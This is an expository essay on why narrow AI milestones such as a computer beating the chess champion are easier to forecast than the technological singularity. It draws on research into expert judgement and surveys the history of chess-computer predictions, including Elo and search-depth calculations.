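# Why narrow AI milestones are easier to forecast than the technological singularity

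## What a milestone forecast and a singularity forecast each claim

Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) predict a narrow milestone, such as a computer beating the world chess champion by a certain year. Others predict that the technological singularity will occur by a certain year. The singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee. Both kinds of forecast have an event and a deadline, but they differ in how easily people can judge, once the deadline passes, whether the forecaster was right.

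Anyone can check the chess forecast by looking up the result of a match. The forecaster should settle a few details beforehand (one game or a whole match, how much thinking time, which champion if rival federations each recognise one), but these are easy to write down. Forecasters call the written rule that decides whether an event has happened a *resolution criterion*. In 1997, the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue collected Carnegie Mellon University's Fredkin Prize for the first computer to defeat a world champion, and the match score showed that Deep Blue had won. A specified achievement that people can check in this way is a *bounded milestone*.

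The singularity forecast has no rule for deciding whether it came true. Suppose the chosen year is 2045, and in that year AI systems do most scientific research, the economy is growing faster than ever before, and most people still go to work. Two well-informed people could agree on every fact about that year and still disagree about whether the singularity had occurred. The singularity is an *open-ended transition*, meaning a broad change in AI or society with no single agreed test for when it has happened.

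### Three senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has at least three main senses, which is part of the trouble. Its use for a turning point in history goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann remarked on accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs. Later writers disagree even about what he meant.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay that later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and the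 explosion would follow.

To settle whether such a machine exists, someone would have to compare it with the cleverest people at every intellectual activity, and nobody has a complete list of those activities. An observer could look for the intelligence explosion itself instead, but there is more than one kind. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes a software explosion driven by better AI software alone, a second type that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that needs AI-driven gains in chip production as well. Writing new software takes much less time than building new factories, so the three could begin at quite different dates.

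Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, emphasized the limits of what people can foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and described their arrival as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, because their careful extrapolations increasingly ended in something they could not imagine. In a mailing-list message, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), he reduced his view to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress after it would be qualitatively harder to understand than any in the past.

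In this sense, a singularity is unpredictable by definition. If better forecasting methods made an event predictable, that would show it was not a singularity.

That point concerns what happens after the singularity, not when it will arrive. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because another writer had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The economist Robin Hanson, who had taken part in an online debate with Vinge, noted that these opinions about timing and speed were not part of Vinge's concept.

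The event Vinge dated would itself be hard to recognise. He allowed four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. A test score would not settle the matter, because he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He listed signs to watch for, such as automation taking over higher and higher levels of work. If no singularity was coming, he expected hardware progress to begin to level off in the early 2000s. An observer can check the direction of each trend, but Vinge set no level at which any of them would decide the question.

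In a mailing-list message headed "Re: Black Goo", the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) argued that if the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then it depends on who is predicting. It would not occur for him if he found a way to say something meaningful about the future of intelligence, however explosively computing power grew. He preferred to use "singularity" for the runaway change and "the horizon" for the limit on prediction. This seems right, and it matters for forecasting because two observers with different powers of foresight could report different dates for the horizon and both be correct.

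*The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. The name comes from mathematics, where the function *y* = 1/*x* has a singularity at *x* = 0 because it grows without limit as *x* approaches zero. Kurzweil wrote that technology's growth rates would stay finite, and that the change would look like a break in history only to people who had not enhanced their own minds.

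An exponential curve has no special point. If some capability grows as *C*(*t*) = *C*₀*e*^(*rt*), then it is multiplied by *e*^(*rs*) over any period of *s* years. The "knee" where the curve seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil also held that the growth rate of information technology is itself rising, which makes the curve steeper but still finite at every date. Somebody therefore has to choose the level that counts as the singularity. Kurzweil chose 2045, according to Wikipedia's article on the book, and expected that a fixed sum of money would by then buy a billion times the power of all present human brains combined. Anyone can look up the price of computing, but whether a given price amounts to a transformation of human life is a separate judgement.

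These senses of "singularity" have conflicting implications for prediction. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, sorted singularity discussions into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The strong claim of the accelerating-change school is that technology follows smooth curves that people can use to predict it. Vinge, by contrast, holds that the models stop working. The events described could also happen separately. Software might improve itself at a runaway pace with consequences that outsiders had foreseen fairly well, or people might merge with their machines along Kurzweil's curve without any machine designing its successor. A forecast of "the singularity by 2045" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster says which sense is meant.

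### From a match result to a singularity

Between the chess match and the singularity lie many events of intermediate breadth. Three terms for the broader ones recur throughout the literature.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) loosely means AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions of AGI and related terms in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers checked. They prefer to define AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, but acknowledge that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many count as "most", so people can disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

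The research group AI Impacts, in its surveys of AI researchers, uses *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) to mean the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues also use the term for a definition from an older survey, in which machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Machines might meet this much lower standard years earlier.

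*Transformative AI* is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition depends on effects, the same system could be transformative if it were adopted but not if it were banned. Forecasting transformative AI therefore also means forecasting laws, investment and habits.

| Event | What an observer would look at | What the forecaster still has to fix |
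|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion | The match result | Length of the match, time limits |
| An AI system earns a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Its marked solutions and that year's medal cut-off | Who marks them, how much time and which tools the system gets |
| AI automates one occupation, such as translation | Tests of the work, or figures on employment | Whether machines must be able to do the work or must actually have taken it over |
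| AI reaches HLMI | Performance and cost on every task | How to test an unlimited list of tasks |
| AI becomes transformative | Economic growth, patterns of work | How large a change, and how much of it AI caused |
| The singularity occurs | No agreed evidence | Which sense of the word, and nearly everything else |

The occupation in the third row introduces a new kind of ambiguity. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. These distinctions hardly matter for a chess match, since the win is the whole event. For translation, a laboratory might have a system that can do the job years before translators lose their work to it. In Sarma and colleagues' example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on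 labour until 2045 could both be right.

The table could suggest that narrow events are clear and broad ones vague. They often are, but breadth and clarity are separate properties. Consider the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Kurzweil expected computers to pass it by the end of the 2020s. The event is narrow, one kind of conversation, and yet the forecast is vague until somebody says how long the conversation lasts, who the judges are and how often the machine must fool them. Kurzweil wrote a separate essay on the rules for a wager on it. In the other direction, a forecast that the world's population will exceed nine billion by 2040 concerns everyone alive, and demographers can settle it. Researchers often translate transformative AI into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth for the same reason. Growth is about as broad as a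 quantity can be, and statistical offices publish it. (The figure alone would not show that AI was the cause.)

A precise rule for a broad idea usually leaves part of it out, though. Sarma and colleagues point out that no one can cleanly resolve a question about "reaching AGI", so forecasting platforms have to substitute concrete criteria that cover less than most people mean by the term. They think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, because narrower criteria are easier to meet. Forecasters may then do well on the platform's question while the one people cared about remains unanswered.

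### Three meanings of "easier"

The claim that milestones are easier to forecast than the singularity can mean that they are easier to state and score. One common scoring method, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, so a forecaster who gave the chess win 80% scores 0.04 if the computer wins and 0.64 if it loses. A singularity forecast can't be scored this way until people agree on whether the singularity happened. In this sense the claim is close to true by definition, but it depends on how clearly the event is defined, and a broad event with a good resolution criterion is just as easy to score.

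Forecasters may also learn more easily from milestones. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes dozens of settled questions. Matches, competitions and fixed tests supply them, often within months, so overconfident forecasters find out and adjust. The singularity has no earlier instances to study. If it happens once, the result will come too late to correct the people who forecast it, and in Vinge's sense it would also make their models useless. Forecasters can practise on smaller questions, but Sarma and colleagues caution that calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events.

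Most people probably mean that milestones are *easier to get right*, so forecasts of them are more accurate. Neither of the other advantages guarantees this. "An earthquake of magnitude 7 or above will strike this city next March" is a clear statement, and seismologists have long records to learn from, but nobody knows how to predict the date.

An event that comes sooner is also not necessarily easier to forecast. Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass every person at every intellectual activity, including chess, so a machine's win over the chess champion cannot come later than the ultraintelligent machine and must be at least as probable by any deadline. Yet someone who predicted every January that no singularity would occur that year could build up an excellent record without knowing much about AI.

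A broad change may be easier to forecast than a single milestone. The date of a particular match depends on one team's funding and one champion's form, whereas a trend made up of thousands of developments may average such accidents out. Kurzweil pooled fifteen lists of major events in biological and technological history, whose compilers disagreed about dates and about what to include, and found the same smooth acceleration in the combined plot. The lists are weak evidence for this, because their compilers were looking back from the present and may have divided recent history more finely. Even so, totals are often steadier than their parts, which helps with forecasting whatever quantity is on the graph. But a singularity forecast also needs the claim that human life changes beyond recognition when the quantity reaches a particular level, and a smooth curve provides no evidence about where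 that level is.

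## Conditions under which experts forecast well

People become good at some kinds of judgement with practice but barely improve at others. Psychologists disagreed for years about how far to trust experts. Researchers in judgement and decision-making kept finding that experts made errors, while cognitive scientists found that experts thought better than novices in nearly every way. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that both groups were right about the people they had studied. The decision researchers had mainly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the cognitive scientists mainly physicists and others whose subject matter does not change.

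Shanteau proposed that an expert needs knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, the mental skills for hard decisions, good decision strategies and a suitable task. He concentrated on the task because earlier researchers had paid little attention to it. In his review of past studies, astronomers, accountants, chess masters, test pilots and grain inspectors performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some parts of their work and badly at others. Experts tended to do well when the task was repetitive, when they found out whether they had been right, when what they were judging was predictable, and when they could break the problem into parts.

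*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating flaws in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They agreed on the two conditions after several years of trying to find out where they disagreed. Experienced nurses on a neonatal ward can sometimes tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, because there are early signs and the nurses have seen many sick babies. A trader has no comparable way to learn which shares will rise, because the price of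 a share would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players do not know which card comes next, but they can learn which bets are favourable. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because people cannot reliably tell a skilled intuition from a mistaken one.

These conditions apply to intuition, but a forecaster can also use a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with human judges. The formulas did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. But to build a formula, a forecaster needs a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that stay much the same. Chess matches meet all three requirements, but the singularity has no past cases and no agreed outcome to measure,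 so forecasters cannot avoid the problem by replacing intuition with a formula.

### A game victory and the singularity

Games are unusually regular. The rules stay the same, a stronger player beats a weaker one at a fairly steady rate, and world champions do not improve suddenly. A forecaster can treat the champion's level as nearly fixed and concentrate on how fast the machines are improving. Parts of the path to a singularity may be regular too, since the price of computing has fallen steadily for decades. But forecasting the singularity means predicting what happens once AI systems do work that only people have done before. Nobody knows whether the old regularities would hold then, although by Vinge's definition of a singularity they would not.

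Forecasters get little repeated practice at predicting game milestones. They can practise predicting the results of individual matches, because programs play thousands of them, but a program's first victory over a world champion happens only once for each game. No forecaster can have seen as many first victories as a neonatal nurse has seen sick babies, and someone who learned from chess might apply the wrong lesson to Go. Forecasters of the singularity have even less to learn from, because it has never happened, but the difference is one of degree.

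Players get feedback on a game quickly, but a forecaster who predicts that a machine will beat the champion within ten years may wait ten years for feedback, unless they also predict how strong the best program will be next year and the year after. People who forecast the singularity can make interim predictions too, and some do, but it is hard to tell what a successful one proves. A program's rating next year bears directly on when it will reach the champion's level, whereas the price of computing next year bears on the singularity only if the forecaster is right about how the two are connected, which the interim results do not test.

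A forecast of a game victory is also easy to break into parts. A traditional chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches, so a forecaster can consider separately how many positions the next machine will search, how well it will score them, and whether anyone will pay for the match. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, recommend breaking up forecasts of human-level AI in the same way. Splitting a question helps when the parts are easier to answer than the whole and the forecaster has not left any out, but nobody can be sure that either condition holds for general AI.

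Armstrong and Sotala went through a longer list of such task properties, drawn partly from Shanteau, before analysing a database of published AI predictions. They found that the only property clearly favouring people who predict when human-level AI will arrive is that everyone expects them to make some errors.

### Political experts and missing feedback

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years testing how well experts whose ordinary work gives them very little feedback could predict political and economic events. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 per cent, above 3.25 per cent or in between. The experts made about 28,000 predictions. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly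 worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same.

In his 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock recalled that political advisers on the left in the 1980s were sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, while those on the right were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. After Mikhail Gorbachev rose to power and the Soviet Union collapsed, both groups explained away their failed predictions. Tetlock called politics an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people can keep their beliefs whatever happens. Famous pundits also have little reason to test their forecasts. In *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, Tetlock and Gardner point out that everyone expects them to beat ordinary people in a forecasting contest, so they have a reputation to lose and little to gain by entering one.

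Someone who predicts a singularity is at least as hard to prove wrong. If the predicted year passes without an obvious change, the forecaster can say that the change has begun but is not yet visible, or that a recession delayed it. Without a resolution criterion, no one can show that either explanation is an excuse.

Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's results that long-term political events must be impossible to predict, since his experts had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. They asked readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody can specify.

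Tetlock's results suggest that the events his experts forecast were not completely unpredictable. The experts fell roughly into two groups, one of which did worse than random guessing. Since the average expert did slightly better than random guessing, the other group must have done better than the average. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, also objects to the common summary that experts are terrible forecasters, because people without expertise did worse. This does not fit well with the remark about newspaper readers, though the gap may have been small. Armstrong and Sotala conclude from Tetlock's work that forecasters deserve more trust if they stay close to the evidence and do not hold rigidly to one theory. Someone who derives the date of the singularity from a single law of history does not meet the second condition.

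Each of Tetlock's questions listed its possible outcomes in advance, and he could later look up which had occurred. The experts still barely beat chance, so clear resolution criteria did not make the events easy to predict.

### What technical background supplies

Unlike other forecasters, AI researchers know which methods are improving and which have stalled, what is holding a system back, and what their colleagues are building. This knowledge is most useful over short periods, because many of the next year's results will come from work already under way. If a program loses narrowly to the champion because it handles long endgames badly, a researcher who knows that a team is testing a fix has a real advantage in predicting the next match.

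Experience in AI research helps much less with forecasting a broad transition than with forecasting a narrow milestone. How soon a new capability changes society depends on what the machine costs to run, whether firms reorganise to use it, whether a government forbids it and how displaced workers vote. Those are questions for people who study economics, technology adoption and politics, and Tetlock's results on experts' political forecasts are not encouraging. Turning a view into a probability is a separate skill, and a researcher may have trained models for twenty years without checking their own calibration. Superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, have had that practice but may know little about AI.

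Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a firm will succeed but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced. Because the analyst does know the firm, it is hard for the analyst or anyone listening to notice where that knowledge stops being relevant. An AI researcher who moves from predicting that a method will soon solve a test to predicting that most jobs will be gone ten years later may also go beyond their expertise without noticing.

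Technical expertise did not keep the founders of artificial intelligence from being overconfident. In 1955, four researchers proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College, in which ten people would spend two months working out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected significant progress on at least one such problem that summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that the organisers were about as expert as anyone could have been. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. The organisers knew from experience what computers could and couldn't do, and they had often succeeded by building a simple model of a problem and then improving it. Language looked like another problem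 of that sort, but it turned out to be far harder.

Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, predicted that the field's optimism would fade. He argued that AI projects repeatedly had early success, made grand claims and then ran into unexpected difficulty, and that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of ordinary language. Armstrong and colleagues consider him remarkably prescient.

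These two famous cases don't show that outsiders forecast better, because many outsiders have been wrong about AI without becoming famous for it. Armstrong and colleagues think that a reasonable person in the 1960s would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus. The comparison does suggest why the insiders' knowledge was not enough. The Dartmouth group knew what its methods had achieved, but a forecaster would also want to consider how often similar hopes had failed, as Dreyfus did.

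### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish achievements that need only more work and money (*grind*) from those that need an idea nobody has yet had (*insight*). People can often predict grind fairly well. Managers can estimate how long a project will take, provided that they are not directly involved in it. Even the release dates predicted for video games, which involve much creative work, are usually over-optimistic but not absurd. Armstrong and Sotala's best example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Thousands of engineers working on separate problems have produced this smooth trend.

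The Riemann hypothesis is an example of a problem that requires insight. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians know exactly what they would have to prove, and have worked on it ever since without finding a proof. Nobody has a good method for predicting when one will arrive. The age of the problem suggests that a proof is probably not coming soon, but that leaves a very wide range of dates.

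Even the order in which insights come is hard to guess. In a 2013 essay, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) retells a story about David Hilbert, who knew as much about mathematics as anyone alive at the time. In a lecture in the early 1920s, he reportedly said that everyone present would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental (not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). He had the order backwards. A mathematician proved the last of these within a few years, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

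A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as narrow and well defined as a milestone can be, but a forecast of its date is still close to worthless. Narrow milestones are easier to forecast correctly than the singularity only if they mostly require steady, routine work, and many do not.

The distinction is one of degree, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Moore's law also depended on many new ideas, but they were small and numerous enough to average out. Suppose, for example, that a goal needs twenty small ideas, one after another, and that each arrives at random after an average wait of one year. The total wait averages 20 years, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 4.5 years. If the goal instead needs one large idea with an average wait of 20 years, the standard deviation is also 20 years. If the large idea's chance of arriving is the same each year, the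 expected wait after ten years without it is still another 20 years.

A forecast that treats AI as grind holds only if AI needs no new insight, and the forecaster has to argue for that separately. Armstrong and Sotala therefore reject the idea that people should prefer such forecasts because grind is predictable. They found that many predictions skipped that argument. For example, a forecaster would estimate when computers would match the brain in operations per second and assume that human-level AI would arrive at the same time. Even an excellent forecast of the hardware might be worthless as a forecast of AI.

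Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala thought that one proposal made a convincing case that it depended on grind, meaning steady work rather than new insight. This was whole brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a human brain in detail and simulate it on a computer. Nobody would need to understand how intelligence works, only to improve scanners and computers until they were good enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agreed that this might be largely an engineering problem but was more cautious. In 2013 nobody had yet emulated even a simple worm, and MIRI thought that much of the remaining neuroscience would be harder to predict than hardware.

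Any one of several insights might be enough for general AI, which would make the wait shorter and less uncertain. Armstrong and Sotala allow for this but say a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming it. People also disagree about whether general AI still requires a new insight, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, where everyone knows what is missing.

### The distance to a threshold

When progress is mostly grind, the simplest forecast extends a line until it reaches a target. Let *y* be the present value of some measure, *g* the amount by which it rises each year and θ the *threshold*, the level at which the forecast event occurs. After *t* years the measure stands at *y* + *gt*. Setting this equal to θ and solving for *t* gives the waiting time:

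*t* = (θ − *y*)/*g*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best program is 400 points below the world champion on a scale of playing strength and gains 40 points a year. At that rate, it will reach the champion's current level in 400/40 = 10 years. If the true rate is 10% higher, it will take 9.1 years, and if the rate is 10% lower, 11.1 years, so a 10% error in the rate moves the date by about a year.

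Suppose a forecaster knows that a score rises by exactly 40 points a year, but knows only that the threshold is between 200 and 800 points away. The wait could be anything from 5 to 20 years. People who extend a trend towards general AI are usually in this position, because they do not know what level is enough.

When only the rate is uncertain, the forecast improves as the program gets closer to the threshold. With 80 points to go, a 10% error in the rate shifts the date by about ten weeks. When the threshold is uncertain, waiting helps much less. After four years at 40 points a year, the gap of 200 to 800 points has become 40 to 640, which leaves a wait of 1 to 16 years. That range is still fifteen years wide. More data on the trend would improve the estimate of *g* but not of θ, so the range begins to narrow only when the measure passes some of the possible thresholds and nothing happens.

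MIRI's essay states the two requirements for a forecast of this kind. Progress on the measure must be predictable enough to extrapolate, and reaching some level of it must robustly imply that human-level AI has arrived. MIRI knew of no measure that met both. A rating in chess meets them well, because the champion has a rating too, and a program that matches it has roughly an even chance of winning. (The formula also assumes a constant rate, and errors in real technology trends tend to grow the further ahead people extend them.)

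### Many requirements and many routes

The formula has only one threshold, but a broad transition may need many separate capabilities, in which case it cannot happen until the last of them is in place. Suppose it needs ten, and a forecaster gives each the same normal distribution of arrival dates, centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and treats the dates as independent. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that one capability exists by date *t*, the probability that all ten do is *F*(*t*)¹⁰. Each capability has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, but the chance that all ten will have arrived by then is 1 in 1,024.

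The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of five years, that is about 7.7 years, so the forecaster should expect the last capability to arrive late in 2047. Someone who estimated 2040 for each capability separately would probably also give 2040 for the whole transition, which is nearly eight years too early.

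In this illustration, the whole transition is easier to date than any single capability, because the standard deviation of the last arrival is only about 2.9 years, compared with 5 for each capability. To date the transition this precisely, a forecaster would need a complete list of requirements and would have to be right about each one. In practice nobody has the complete list, and one forgotten requirement with a much later date, such as a change in the law, could determine when the transition happens.

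The dates are also unlikely to be independent. MIRI lists events that could speed up or slow down AI as a whole, including an end to Moore's law, a collapse of society, a reluctance to build machines more powerful than people, and a race between governments like the one that followed the launch of Sputnik. Any of these would move many dates in the same direction. If each pair of dates in the example has a correlation of 0.5, the last capability arrives about 5.4 years after the mean instead of 7.7, but the standard deviation rises to about 4.1 years, so the forecaster is less sure of the date. If one general method supplied all ten capabilities at once, there would be no extra delay.

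The date of an outcome depends on the number of possible routes to it as well as its requirements, because the first route to succeed sets the date. Vinge proposed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, any one of which would be enough. If four independent routes each had the distribution in the example, the first would succeed about 5.1 years before the mean, and with ten routes it would be about 7.7 years before. A game victory can also have several routes, when rival teams try different methods.

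Whether requirements or routes matter more depends on which event the forecaster means. The arrival of one superhuman intelligence might need only one successful project, although that project would have requirements of its own. Forethought's full-stack intelligence explosion needs AI-driven gains in software, chip technology and chip production, so its timing depends on the slowest of the three. Two forecasters could agree on all ten dates in the example and still differ by about fifteen years over the singularity if one thinks any of the ten developments would bring it about and the other thinks it needs them all.

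## Chess and Go: how forecasts of game victories fared

The best-known early forecast of a computer's victory at chess was almost thirty years too early, even though chess should be the most favourable case for the view that narrow milestones are easy to forecast. Programs improved steadily for decades, and people could see how far they still had to go. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, but some prominent forecasts put a computer's victory much later than it came.

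### Forty years of chess forecasts

In November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave a banquet address he had prepared with Allen Newell, with whom he wrote some of the first AI programs. In the address, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who had read about the program behind this prediction and laughed, because "I knew too much about chess".

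The expert was right to laugh at the forecast. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that programmers could not get a machine to follow all the rules of chess until 1958, and that it took another eight years for a program to play as well as an average tournament player. Simon still defended the forecast the year after Deep Blue's win, in an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He called his and Newell's four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. That is hard to accept unless forecasts are judged only by whether the event happened, regardless of when.

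In 1968, John McCarthy, another founder of AI, lost a friendly game to David Levy, an International Master, one rank below grandmaster. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him that none would. Other researchers joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes grew to £1,250. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating a program called Chess 4.7, as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* recounts. No program beat him in a match until December 1989, more than a decade after the bet's deadline, when Deep Thought won all four games.

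Levy's predictions beyond his own bet were less successful. In a 1973 passage reproduced on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, he speculated that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He had seen little conceptual progress in twenty years and assumed that a champion would require some. Similar doubts persisted in 1984, when, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. In January 1988 a journalist asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He said "No way," but Deep Thought did it ten months later.

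In 1990 specialists still disagreed about how soon a machine would beat Kasparov. Hsu and three fellow graduate students had built Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon University, and most of the team had since moved to IBM. They believed its successor could win "perhaps as soon as 1992". Hans Berliner led a rival project at the university. That same year, he and his colleagues concluded from experiments with their own machine, Hitech, that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time" (quoted in Regan, *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*).

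Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* also appeared in 1990. Nine years later, the Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reported that he had predicted the champion's defeat by 1998. Kurzweil later said he based the forecast on how many moves ahead a player must look to reach each level of chess and on the growth of computing power. The newspaper's account was written after the event, so it is weaker evidence than the book's own wording, but the forecast would still have come true if the book's deadline was a year or two later.

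Kasparov beat Deep Blue, IBM's successor to Deep Thought, 4–2 in 1996, but lost the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admitted he had expected Kasparov to win the rematch "quite easily", although he also thought a machine was bound to win sooner or later.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened | Error |
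|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer is world champion by 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 | Over 29 years too early |
| 1968 | McCarthy | A program beats Levy by 1978 | Deep Thought did so in December 1989 | About 11 years too early |
| 1973 | Levy | No program becomes an International Master before 2000 | Hitech's rating passed the required level in 1988 | About 12 years too late |
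| 1988 | Kasparov | No computer beats a grandmaster before 2000 | Deep Thought did so that November | At least 11 years too late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | A machine beats Kasparov, perhaps by 1992 | Deep Blue did so in 1997 | About 5 years too early |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | A computer beats the champion by 1998 | Deep Blue did so in 1997 | None |

### How speed became playing strength

Unlike Simon and Newell, the forecasters of 1990 had measurements of how a computer's speed related to its strength at chess.

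Chess programmers measure a program's search depth in *plies*, where one ply is a move by one player. A typical position offers about 38 moves, so looking one ply further multiplies the number of positions by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning reduces that factor to about six by abandoning a move as soon as one reply shows it is worse than an alternative. The program then scores the positions at the end of each line, mainly by counting pieces and judging where they stand, and works backwards to find its best first move.

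Chess players measure strength by *Elo rating*, a number calculated from a player's results against rated opponents. If one player's rating is *x* points above another's, the stronger player should take this share of the points:

*p* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*x*/400))

Under the Elo rating system, two players with equal ratings are each expected to score half the points, and a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 76%. The World Chess Federation adopted the system around 1970. From then on, forecasters could rate the best program and the best human on one scale and check each year how much of the gap remained.

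In the 1970s, programmers noticed that ratings rose almost in a straight line with search depth, by about 200 points for each extra ply. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, confirmed this by making versions of Belle play one another at different depths. Since one ply costs six times as many positions, a computer that is *s* times faster should gain about

Δ*R* = 200 × log₆ *s*

rating points. Doubling the speed is worth about 77 points. If speed doubled every two years, hardware alone would add nearly 40 points a year.

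Hsu and colleagues projected that their planned chess machine would reach a rating of 3400, far above any human's. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and had recently performed at a level of about 2600. The new machine would examine a billion a second, about 1,300 times as many, which is enough to search four plies deeper. They estimated that the extra depth would add 800 points.

Their projection was wrong in two ways. The hardware took longer to build than they hoped, and in 1997 Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, a fifth of what they had planned. It also played less well than its speed implied. The formula gives a machine of that speed a rating of about 3220, but Regan estimated its level at 2850, give or take 190, by comparing its moves in the 1997 match with those preferred by a much stronger later program. One likely reason is that each extra ply adds less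 strength than the one before, as Thompson and a colleague had found in a follow-up experiment once Belle was searching more than seven plies deep. Hsu and colleagues overestimated the machine's strength by hundreds of points but were still right that it would win, because a rating of 3400 was far more than it needed.

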